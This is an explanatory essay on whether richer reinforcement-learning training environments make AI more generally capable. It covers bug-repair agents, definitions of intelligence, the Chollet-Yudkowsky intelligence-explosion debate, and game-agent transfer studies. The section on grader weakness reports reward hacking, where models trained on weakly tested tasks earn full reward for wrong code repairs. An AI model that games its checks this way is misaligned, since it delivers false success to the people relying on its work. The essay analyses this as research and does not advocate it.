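# Whether richer training environments can raise machine intelligence, and whether the gains are bounded or exponential

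## What counts as a richer training environment, and as more intelligence?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring the outcomes of its actions and adjusting the program so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. For decades researchers used the method mainly for games and robots. Developers of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, now use it to turn text predictors into agents, which use tools and take many steps towards a goal. The agents practise in training environments such as board games, simulated kitchens, copies of online shops or folders of source code with a terminal attached.

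The 2025 *Workshop on Scaling Environments for Agents* at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, treated the structure, fidelity and diversity of environments as something to scale up, alongside model size, data and computing power. The hope is that better training environments will make machines more capable in general, perhaps at an accelerating pace. Testing this requires first defining what makes one set of environments richer than another and what counts as more intelligence.

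### Learning to repair a bug

Suppose a user complains that a calendar program gives the wrong weekday for 29 February. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on thousands of such complaints from public code repositories (a repository is a project's folder of source code). The agent starts with the complaint and an isolated copy of the repository from before the repair. It types commands, and the computer returns the output of each one. For the calendar complaint, it might list the files, search for the weekday function, open the file, rewrite a few lines, run the code and submit. The project's tests run only after the agent submits, so an attempt with dozens of steps receives a single score, which is 1 if the repaired code passes and 0 otherwise.

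The *environment* here is the isolated computer: its files and running programs, the commands it accepts, and what each command does. The *task* is the leap-year complaint and its tests. A *rollout* (also called a "trajectory" or "episode" in many papers) is one attempt, from complaint to score, and the *grader* is the program that runs the tests. The *policy* is the rule that picks the next action. Here it is a language model with 72 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. The model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, given everything typed and printed so far.

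Learning comes from comparison. Golubev and colleagues ran ten rollouts per bug with the same policy, and the ten differ because the model draws each fragment of text at random from its own probabilities. They then gave each rollout an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If three of the ten attempts pass, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.5 and each failing one about −0.65. The update changes the parameters to make every fragment of text in a passing attempt more probable and every fragment in a failing one less probable, including the pointless steps of a good attempt and the sound steps of a bad one. Then the loop starts again with other bugs. A task is useful only while the agent sometimes solves it and sometimes doesn't, because if all ten attempts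 pass or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the bug (leaving aside a penalty that the researchers added for overlong attempts).

A network with random parameters would practically never repair a bug and receive a reward of 1, so this kind of training comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Golubev and colleagues began with a pretrained model that solved about 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test set of real bug reports. Its main problem was badly formatted commands. They let it attempt the training tasks, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed, and trained it to imitate those, which raised its score to about 20%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues reported in *Arctic-SWE* that they had raised a model of only 4 billion parameters from 47.4% to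 65.0% on most of the same test set, using the same basic loop with better engineering and cleaner tasks.

Researchers call the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can check the result without a human judge. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that examples written or checked by people are expensive and limited to what people know, whereas an environment keeps producing new experience as long as someone pays for the computing.

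The grader is the weak point. Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 bug-repair tasks that had passed the usual quality check, which requires the tests to fail on the broken code and pass on the official repair. They had a language model write plausible but wrong repairs and ran the tests on those. On 5,351 of the tasks (30%), a wrong repair earned full reward. Training on such tasks encourages reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the work the task was meant to require.

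### Richer in what respect?

Developers can enrich the bug-repair setup in several different ways. They can make it more diverse, for instance by adding web shops, spreadsheets and strategy games to the code repositories. They can make it more complex by replacing one-line bugs with changes that run through seven files, where a mistake in the third breaks the sixth. They can also make it more realistic. A language model can simulate the terminal by generating plausible output, which takes few resources, but Huang and colleagues note that this sacrifices realism. Some developers compromise with a frozen snapshot of a real database. Others run real browsers and operating systems, where an agent encounters pop-up windows and buttons that look alike.

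An environment can have one of these properties without the others. Chess, for example, is deep but doesn't replicate a real-world task, while a perfect replica of an expenses form might take only two clicks to complete. An experiment that increases all these properties at once can't show which one helped.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) object in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that researchers use "environment scaling" for three different activities, which differ in what the developer adds. To separate them, they first define an environment as an executable set of rules that specifies the possible states, the available actions, how actions change the state, what the agent observes, and what signals it receives, such as test results. A task adds a goal, constraints, starting conditions and a check for success without changing the rules.

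Adding *trajectories* means collecting more or better attempts at much the same tasks, such as the 6,548 successful repairs that Golubev and colleagues gathered. Adding *tasks* means setting new goals under fixed rules. Zhang and colleagues cite TaskCraft, which generates tool-use assignments of adjustable depth and breadth while the agent's interface stays the same. Adding *rule-sets* means building worlds that respond differently. For this, Zhang and colleagues cite EnvScaler, which writes new tool environments as programs and changes the tools and the rules for using them.

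They also offer a test for whether a rule-set is new. An agent acts in two environments under a range of probing policies, producing records of what it did, what it observed and what signals it received. If no policy produces a different distribution of records in the two environments, they count as one, however different their code. The test matters when developers advertise large numbers of environments. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that the Qwen3-Coder model trained across 20,000 parallel environments. That figure is the number of copies that ran at once, and we can't infer the number of rule-sets from it. Thousands of repositories that share one terminal and one kind of test are most naturally read as thousands of tasks within one rule-set.

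Zhang and colleagues believe that only new rule-sets teach an agent to adapt when the rules change. In their position paper, they support this more with definitions than with training runs. They concede that an agent that will only be used in one stable interface may get most of the practical benefit from more tasks in that interface.

### Two definitions of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the definition that fits this subject most directly, since environments are built into it. Intelligence, they wrote, "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula adds up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

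Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

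An environment can be complex in this sense without being difficult. They describe a world so intricate that its description is very long, but which gives the agent full reward whatever it does, so there is nothing to learn. People who build training environments usually use "complexity" to mean how much the agent has to work out or plan, which K does not measure.

Legg and Hutter's definition limits Υ to a maximum of 1. They admit only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so V can't exceed 1 either. They also measure program length on a machine where no valid program forms the beginning of another, which ensures that the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1. Υ is the weighted sum of the V values, so it has the same limit. The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no computer could run. Υ therefore can't grow exponentially forever, but this limit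 comes from the scale and doesn't prove that intelligence itself stops increasing. A different measure can show the same progress as a different curve.

The definition has problems. K is not computable, so any practical test must approximate it, as Legg and Veness (2011) try to do in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The ranking of two agents can also depend on the machine chosen to measure program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, and without it there is little justification for the particular weights.

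François Chollet, who had argued in 2017 that a mind's surroundings limit its intelligence, proposed a rival definition two years later. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he identifies intelligence with efficiency in acquiring new skills. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the behaviour needed in the test departs from the simplest behaviour that would have sufficed in training. If two agents with equal priors reach the same skill at the same unfamiliar job, one after a hundred practice tasks and the other after ten thousand equally informative ones, the first is more intelligent. Chollet argues that "high skill is not high intelligence",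 because developers can raise a system's skill with unlimited data or built-in knowledge, and skill gained that way doesn't indicate how the system will cope with something new.

Adding training environments therefore doesn't necessarily raise intelligence by this measure. It also adds experience, which is in the denominator, so the quotient falls unless the extra practice improves skill at unfamiliar tasks enough to offset it. However, Chollet holds that a better curriculum gets more skill out of the same learner and so increases the intelligence it displays. He doesn't set a ceiling like Legg and Hutter's, and he sees no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as the upper limit.

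Critics have found this definition too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Chollet turned his idea into ARC, a benchmark of small coloured-grid puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure only aptitude for such puzzles.

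The two definitions are more similar than they look. Legg and Hutter choose not to penalize an agent for using more computing power, but learning quickly from little data still raises Υ in their formula, because a slow learner loses reward while it is finding out how a world works.

### Why the training score is not enough

Liu and colleagues stress-tested their training software by having a model practise on the same 160 bugs for more than 200 passes, which they called overfitting. Its average reward reached about 96%. Such a gain raises Υ very little, because a code repository takes an enormous number of bits to describe and so has a minute weight. Any loss in simpler worlds could cancel the gain. On Chollet's measure the gain counts for nothing, because a test made of the practice material has zero generalisation difficulty. Legg and Hutter make the same point with Deep Blue, IBM's chess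 computer, which scores very low on their scale, below a crude program that only keeps statistics on which action led to reward after which observation.

Training scores can even fall as a model improves. When Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests on their weakly graded tasks, the model earned less reward in training but did better on unfamiliar bugs.

Testing an agent only in its training environment can hide small gains, or even losses, elsewhere, as Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*. They trained language models in one environment at a time and tested them in five: an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a text-based household and a grid world. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on household chores gained 78.6 percentage points on those chores and an average of 4.9 in the other four environments. A 7-billion-parameter model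 trained in the grid world gained 21.8 points there but lost an average of 3.2 elsewhere, with its score in the shop falling from 28.6 to 10.3.

A claim about general capability needs at least a test in a held-out environment, one kept entirely out of training. Held-out tasks are a weaker check. Golubev and colleagues tested their agent on bugs from months that the training data did not cover, and it solved 35% and 32% of them, which is good evidence that it had learned to repair bugs it had never seen. But the terminal, commands and style of grading were the same as in training, so in Zhang and colleagues' terms, the agent faced new tasks under old rules.

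Testing a model in a held-out environment is only a minimum requirement, because that environment may closely resemble the training environments or be described in the pretraining data. Chollet asks for test tasks unknown to the developers as well as to the system, since a developer who knows the test can build the answers in. To attribute a gain to *richness* rather than to training in general, an experimenter has to train one copy of a model in a few environments and another in many, give both the same number of rollouts, and then test them in an environment that is new to both.

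## Why do some expect environments to raise machine intelligence, and others expect them to cap it?

The argument over whether environments raise or limit machine intelligence is older than training language models in them. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet argued that the environment would prevent such an explosion, a hypothetical runaway process in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known defender of the idea, answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

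Chollet used "environment" much more broadly than "training environment", to include the body, language, upbringing, books, tools and other people. He thought richer surroundings were the main thing that makes minds more capable, so he expected a machine that redesigned only its own brain to gain little.

### Is any intelligence general?

Chollet starts by claiming that intelligence is always specific to a situation. Octopuses and humans are each good at being what they are, and he doubts that a human brain would last more than a few days in an octopus's body. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

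Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but considers it irrelevant, because most of those possible problems come from worlds without any pattern, and ours has patterns. He illustrates this with programs that predict the flips of a possibly biased coin. One program always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It's perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession:

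probability of heads = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2), after M heads and N tails

This program, which uses Laplace's rule, starts with a 1/2 chance of heads and moves to 5/6 after four heads in a row. After a couple of hundred flips, it predicts the first program's coin about as well as the first program does, and it can also learn to predict a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on 1/3 for heads, whereas a person notices the cycle and predicts nearly every flip. On a fair coin, Laplace's rule loses very little by allowing for a bias that isn't there.

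The disagreement is mostly about the word "general". Chollet is right that nothing is general if the word means being good at every conceivable problem. But it can also mean being good across the kinds of worlds we're likely to encounter. Generality in that sense comes in degrees. People are more general than octopuses, and a machine could be more general than people. Legg and Hutter's formula relies on a similar idea when it gives simple worlds the most weight.

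### How much experience does a mind need?

Chollet infers that mind, senses and surroundings have to develop together. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't raise output if the rest of the line stays the same. His evidence includes feral children, who grow up without human culture and, he says, can no longer acquire language when they return to society.

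According to Yudkowsky, feral children show that human brains need company to develop, but not how much information that company supplies. Evolution had no reason to build a brain that could develop without something that was always there. The visual cortex needs light during childhood for the same reason, and a designer might be able to avoid either requirement. His main objection is that, although everyone agrees a mind needs some experience to turn general ability into skill at a particular problem, "some" could mean three days or three decades.

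Yudkowsky chose three days because of AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had started from a large collection of human games. AlphaGo Zero learned without them, by playing against itself, and passed all human knowledge of Go in three days. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a later system couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning.

The example refutes the idea that a machine must always absorb a culture's accumulated knowledge before it can surpass it, but it is weaker evidence about science. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, point out that the rules of Go keep the search manageable, and that self-play of this kind can't by itself produce discoveries that combine insights from distant fields. A computer can also play Go far faster than people can, so three days of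 self-play gave it an enormous amount of practice. The amount of experience a machine needs may differ greatly between Go and medicine.

### Which part is the bottleneck?

Chollet thinks the environment, rather than the brain, now holds human intelligence back. A gifted child 10,000 years ago would probably have heard a single language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and faced few intellectual challenges. Modern surroundings are better, but he sees no sign that they offer more than our brains could use. If brains were the limiting factor, people with exceptionally high IQs should achieve proportionally exceptional things, and he says they don't.

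Yudkowsky replies that people differ too little for us to learn much from this comparison. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than his neighbours' or ten thousand times faster. He also probably didn't have complex mental machinery that others lacked, because sexual reproduction shuffles genes. If an adaptation needs ten parts and half the population carries each one, only about one person in a thousand has all ten. Yudkowsky adds that Chollet's reasoning would also have ruled out human achievements such as building rockets, because even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build them.

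Chollet also holds that no single AI could outdo the civilisation that made it, which has billions of brains and thousands of years of accumulated tools. Yudkowsky answers that brains communicating by speech don't combine their abilities very efficiently. His example is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated online under four chess masters.

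Yudkowsky grants that the environment plays a large role. He imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can't run new physics or biology experiments, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster instead of 1,000 times. On that guess, external delays would cancel 95% of the speed-up, but the remaining 50-fold speed-up would still transform the field.

In a blog post about Chollet's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that intelligence alone has rarely allowed individuals to change history. However, he thinks even a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than ours. He also disagrees with Chollet about science, which he says has been accelerating because scientists use each advance to make more. For example, quantum physics helped engineers build computers, and physicists now run simulations on them. Barak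 expects the acceleration to continue through better tools rather than simulated geniuses.

### Linear or exponential?

Chollet's last premise is that self-improvement is common and doesn't lead to explosive growth. Better manufacturing robots can make still better ones, a larger empire has more military means to expand, and money earns more money. In each case, he argues, other parts of the system become bottlenecks and opponents resist, so progress follows a straight line or an S-curve. His closest comparison to a self-improving AI is science. As knowledge grows, training takes longer and researchers' fields get narrower. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before.

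Yudkowsky considers a graph of world economic output enough to refute this. Output has grown exponentially, so whenever an input ran short, people must have found more of it or managed without it. This growth disproves Chollet's sweeping claim that no complex real-world system keeps multiplying by a constant factor. But economic output isn't a measure of intelligence, and it rose partly because more people and machines were producing it.

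Yudkowsky broadly accepts Chollet's description of recent science, though he blames bureaucracy for the pattern. Barak sees acceleration instead. Their disagreement is partly about measurement, because none of them proposes a unit for counting discoveries, and without one the same history can appear as a straight line or a rising curve. The term "self-improving" is similarly imprecise. Yudkowsky is willing to apply it to any process that feeds itself, but he notes that this would include both empires and nuclear chain reactions, which run at very different speeds.

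He agrees that growth must stop eventually, since matter and usable energy are finite. But he rejects the inference that it must stop at a safe or modest level, which he calls "bounded, therefore harmless". He gives the example of a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but would still kill anyone near it in a fireproof suit. This point is logical, so it holds whatever the facts about AI turn out to be. Knowing that a ceiling exists is useful in practice only if we also know roughly how high it is.

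### Has Chollet changed his mind?

eWeek's *AI Skeptic Slashes AGI Timeline to 5 Years* reported in August 2025 that Chollet had halved his estimate of the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can learn and do whatever people can. His reason was that models had begun to adapt to new problems while working on them, instead of only reapplying memorised templates.

He also described agents that break each newly learned skill into reusable parts and upload them to a library shared with millions of other agents. Knowledge would compound in such a system, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier insistence on linear progress. But the shared library fits his older belief that most human intelligence lies in shared culture rather than in individual brains.

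According to Summify's summary of a 2026 talk, he attributes the success of coding agents to training with rewards that a program can check, and not necessarily to higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

Chollet also still believes in a limit, but he now places it in learning itself, not in the mind's surroundings as he did in 2017. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and criticises a recent post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He means the rate at which a mind turns experience into general understanding. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly spherical.

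Towell objects that human minds may be close to optimal only for the problems our ancestors faced. People can consider about seven items at once, while a protein's shape depends on thousands of interacting parts. Decades of human effort didn't solve the problem of predicting those shapes, but the AI system AlphaFold did. Chollet could reply that he counts memory and speed separately from intelligence. That answer would preserve his definition, but we still wouldn't know how much a machine with vastly more memory and speed could do.

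### The case for richer environments

Yudkowsky defends the power of better minds, while the main case for better environments comes from researchers at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) and their collaborators. They start from the premise, which Chollet could accept, that a mind's surroundings determine what it has to learn.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its various abilities all serve to maximise reward in an environment. A squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger, for example, must recognise good nuts, handle them on branches and in snow, decide where to bury them, remember the places and mislead thieves. This simple goal requires perception, movement, planning, memory and social skill because the forest is complicated. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need a similar range of abilities, perhaps including persuading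 children to make less mess. The paper concludes that the choice of reward may not matter very much as long as the environment is rich.

Silver and colleagues conjecture that an agent able to learn well by trial and error would develop general intelligence in an environment as complex as the natural world. Their example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi. In Go, its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that signal it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

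In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat dismisses the claim as "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that the paper repeats its thesis instead of offering specific evidence. Part of the thesis is true almost by definition, because if an agent can't succeed in an environment without planning, then any agent that succeeds there can plan. It is uncertain whether trial and error will find the successful behaviour in a reasonable time, and whether a given environment requires a general ability or also rewards a narrow trick. The agents that Xi and colleagues trained on household chores improved enormously at chores but only slightly elsewhere, so at least one fairly simple environment required little general ability.

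Four years later, two members of the same team, Silver and Sutton (2025), argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that models trained to imitate people are running out of useful material, and that imitation cannot produce a theorem or technology nobody has discovered yet. A fixed method of generating artificial data doesn't solve this, because the agent soon outgrows it, whereas an environment keeps producing data suited to the agent's current level. They cite AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics program, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking system, and went on to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

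Silver and Sutton also believe that human judges impose a ceiling. Suppose an AI invents a cake recipe. If an expert scores the recipe by reading it, the AI can't learn anything the expert fails to appreciate, but it can if people bake the cake and report how it tastes. Silver and Sutton call rewards that measure consequences in this way "grounded", and they want agents to pursue them over months or years in a continuous stream of experience instead of in short conversations. They also argue from history that an AI trained only on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that people got beyond such ideas by testing them against the world.

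Silver and Sutton nevertheless expect the physical world to slow progress. A new drug, for example, still needs trials that take time, and they suggest that such delays may act as "a natural brake" on self-improvement. Chollet makes a similar argument about bottlenecks, but Silver and Sutton still expect experience to carry AI well beyond human ability in many fields.

### Environments that never run out

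A rich environment can still run out of things to teach. Hughes and colleagues therefore argue that superhuman AI will need to be open-ended, and they define this from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another, such as aircraft designs or game strategies. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the items up to time t, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

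- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, some later item T′ has E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The novelty condition means that an observer who stops learning at any point will always meet something harder to predict later. The learnability condition means that watching for longer always helps the observer predict what comes next. A television showing random noise isn't novel in this sense, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, they have nothing left to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

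By this standard, a model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended for an observer who can learn the dataset. Hughes and colleagues accept that, in principle, some dataset might contain everything a superhuman AI needs, but they doubt that anyone could efficiently collect it in advance, because people rarely record in full how they make discoveries.

Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, a DeepMind agent that practised in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. A program kept choosing the variants from which AdA could learn most. New abilities kept appearing for about a month of training and then began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and size of the agent's neural network, and they conclude that further progress would require both a richer environment and a more capable agent. Chollet had said much the same about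 minds and their surroundings in 2017, but he took it as a reason to expect slow progress, while Hughes and colleagues take it as a plan for building better systems.

### The laboratories' bet

The current version of this plan relies on quantity. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says the leading AI laboratories are betting that training models on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of diverse environments will give the models general problem-solving skills. These would include the ability to make progress on an open-ended project for weeks, despite errors and ambiguity.

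One objection is that these models learn very inefficiently. Patel puts their efficiency during training at about a millionth of a human's. Optimists reply that a laboratory pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. They care about how quickly the finished model learns within a single session, which they believe training in environments is improving. A new employee may need six months to become productive. If a model could keep six months of work in its context window, the text it can take into account at once, it could learn the job without any change to its parameters.

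Patel doubts that any environment could teach an AI to match Lyndon Johnson in politics or Elon Musk in the rocket business, since nobody can replay an election a thousand times. He also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that models trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones. Patel reasons that if skills don't carry over from short tasks to long ones, they may not carry over from office tasks to founding a business either. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

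Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, was not confident that extending current methods would be enough to reach AGI. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that it would probably take one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning and memory.

### The disagreements that evidence could settle

The laboratories' bet depends first on transfer, that is, on whether practice in thousands of environments improves a model in environments unlike any of them. If it does, the bet is sound, and Chollet's view that intelligence is tied to its situation becomes much less convincing. If the gains are limited to tasks similar to those in training, developers will have to build a new environment for nearly every skill, and progress can go no faster than they can build them.

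It is also unclear how much experience a well-trained agent needs when it faces something new. Chollet and Yudkowsky agree that it needs some. An agent that needs a few hours of practice could take on an unfamiliar job far sooner than one that needs a million attempts, especially if each attempt takes months in the real world.

People also disagree about how easily AI developers can get around a data shortage. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage will slow an intelligence explosion but won't stop it from accelerating. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts more weight on the delay and suggests it could be welcome.

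Finally, the two sides disagree about whether AI's contribution to AI research makes progress accelerate. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis in August 2026, credits self-improvement for the recent leap in Google's models, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. He is describing his own company's products, and his claim is compatible with both views. In 2017, Chollet expected people to use AI to build better AI but still predicted roughly linear progress. To decide between him and Yudkowsky, researchers would have to measure whether each generation of models shortens the time needed for an equally large improvement in the next.

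## Does a wider variety of training worlds help game-playing agents and robots?

The laboratories' bet depends on transfer, and some of the most careful early measurements of it come from video games. Researchers used to test most game-playing agents on the same levels they had practised on, so a high score could mean that an agent had learned to play the game, or only that it had learned which buttons to press on those levels.

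Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to tell the two apart. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so the researchers could make as many levels as they liked and knew which ones an agent had seen.

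### How many levels does it take to learn a game?

Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth agent got a fresh level at every attempt and saw about 2 million in all. Every agent practised for the same 256 million time steps, so they differed only in the variety of their experience. The researchers tested all nine on new levels. They ran the whole experiment with a small image-processing network and again with a deeper one. The table gives the share of levels the agents solved.

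| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

The agents trained on 100 levels solved almost all of those but failed on a third of the new ones. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to bring its scores on training and new levels within two points of each other, and the small network needed about 16,000.

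The agents memorised small sets of levels because this earned the same reward as learning to judge jumps. With 100 levels, an agent had about 2.5 million time steps for each, and an attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps, so it played every level thousands of times. It could therefore collect the coin by recognising a level from its appearance and repeating a route that had worked before. When new levels keep arriving, remembered routes are useless, and the agent needs the general skill of judging jumps to earn the reward.

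A deeper network and randomness during training can also reduce memorising. The deeper network solved 91% of new levels after training on 2,000, slightly more than the small network did with unlimited levels. Agents with only 500 training levels also did better on new ones when the researchers blanked out random patches of the picture, and better still when they replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on its network and training method as well as on the game.

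CoinRun is one simple game, so some of the same researchers built fifteen more. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) presented all sixteen as Procgen and described training separate agents on each game, with 100 to 100,000 levels. Almost all the agents memorised small sets of levels, and some games took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many of the games, a larger set eventually raised the *training* score too. The researchers think the agents learned skills on the easier levels in a large set that they could use on the harder ones.

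The researchers also ran an experiment with levels in a fixed order, as in older video games. The agent always started on the first level, moved to the next if it succeeded, and went back to the start if it failed. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers put the levels in a random order, they found that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

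### What happens when the rules vary too?

An agent that masters every level of CoinRun has shown only that it can play that game. The levels differ in layout, but a jump always works the same way and the goal is always the coin. In the terms Zhang and colleagues use, the levels are thousands of tasks under one set of rules.

DeepMind's XLand varied the goals as well. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the landscape, places cubes, spheres and pyramids in it, and gives each player a goal. The program builds goals from simple relations such as being near, holding or seeing something. One player might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and another might have to stay out of an opponent's sight, as in hide-and-seek. The agent trained on 700,000 such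 games against other agents, and saw only a first-person picture and a statement of its own goal.

The researchers tested the agent on 11,746 generated tasks and on 42 handwritten tasks kept out of training, including versions of Capture the Flag and King of the Hill. It earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve. That is a low bar, because the agent receives reward for every moment its goal is satisfied, so even a brief, clumsy success counts. Stooke and colleagues describe its behaviour as generally useful rather than optimal for any one task. For example, it would move things around until it recognised that it had reached a rewarding state. About 30 more minutes of training on a new task often improved its score drastically, while an agent trained from scratch often failed completely.

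AdA, the agent whose progress Hughes and colleagues saw level off after a month, trained in a second version of this world. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team added rules that differ from task to task. In one task, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. Such rules can be hidden from the player, who then has to find them by experiment, and a wrong combination may destroy an object the player needs. This comes much closer to what Zhang and colleagues mean by a new environment, because the same action has different consequences in different tasks.

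AdA's parameters stay fixed during a test, so it can improve only by remembering. It gets several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after every trial, but AdA keeps its memory of earlier ones. On the test task Wrong Pair Disappears, it spent the first trials trying combinations of objects. Once it had found the right one, it collected those objects more and more directly, and by the eighth trial it came close to the score of a copy that had extra training on the test tasks.

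AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks, and the second trial usually helped most. On 30 handwritten tasks, its scores rose about as steeply from trial to trial as those of human players, and at first perhaps more steeply. The absolute scores are harder to compare because the players complained of lag. Both AdA and the players improved within minutes, but AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps in the same family of worlds, which is more than a century of play at normal speed.

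To test how much variety mattered, the team trained agents of the same size on two pools of tasks. The smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games to make 200 million tasks, so each world appeared in 50,000 of them. The larger pool combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make 25 billion tasks. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, and the gain was largest on the tasks where agents did worst. The advantage was greater for a large network than for a small one. The team suspects that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a limited pool, as the CoinRun agents overfitted 100 levels.

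Larger networks also did better in general. The team compared networks whose main component had between 6 million and 265 million parameters and found roughly a power law. Let y be the agent's score, where 1 is the score of the copy with extra training, and let N be the number of parameters. Then

1 − y ≈ c × N^(−a)

where c and a are constants. Each time the network doubles in size, the remaining shortfall shrinks by the same proportion. The benefit was greater when the agent had more trials, so size helped more with adapting to a task than with succeeding at the first attempt. After accounting for the cost of computing, however, the team found that the largest network was not always the best choice.

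AdA's failures also show how much the content of the training tasks matters. In a task called Spacer Tool, the player must use one object to move another. People could do it but AdA couldn't. The team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had very little practice with them despite billions of training tasks.

The larger of the two pools had 12.5 times as many worlds and ten times as many games, so we can't tell from the comparison whether new landscapes or new games helped more.

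### Which kind of variety does a robot need?

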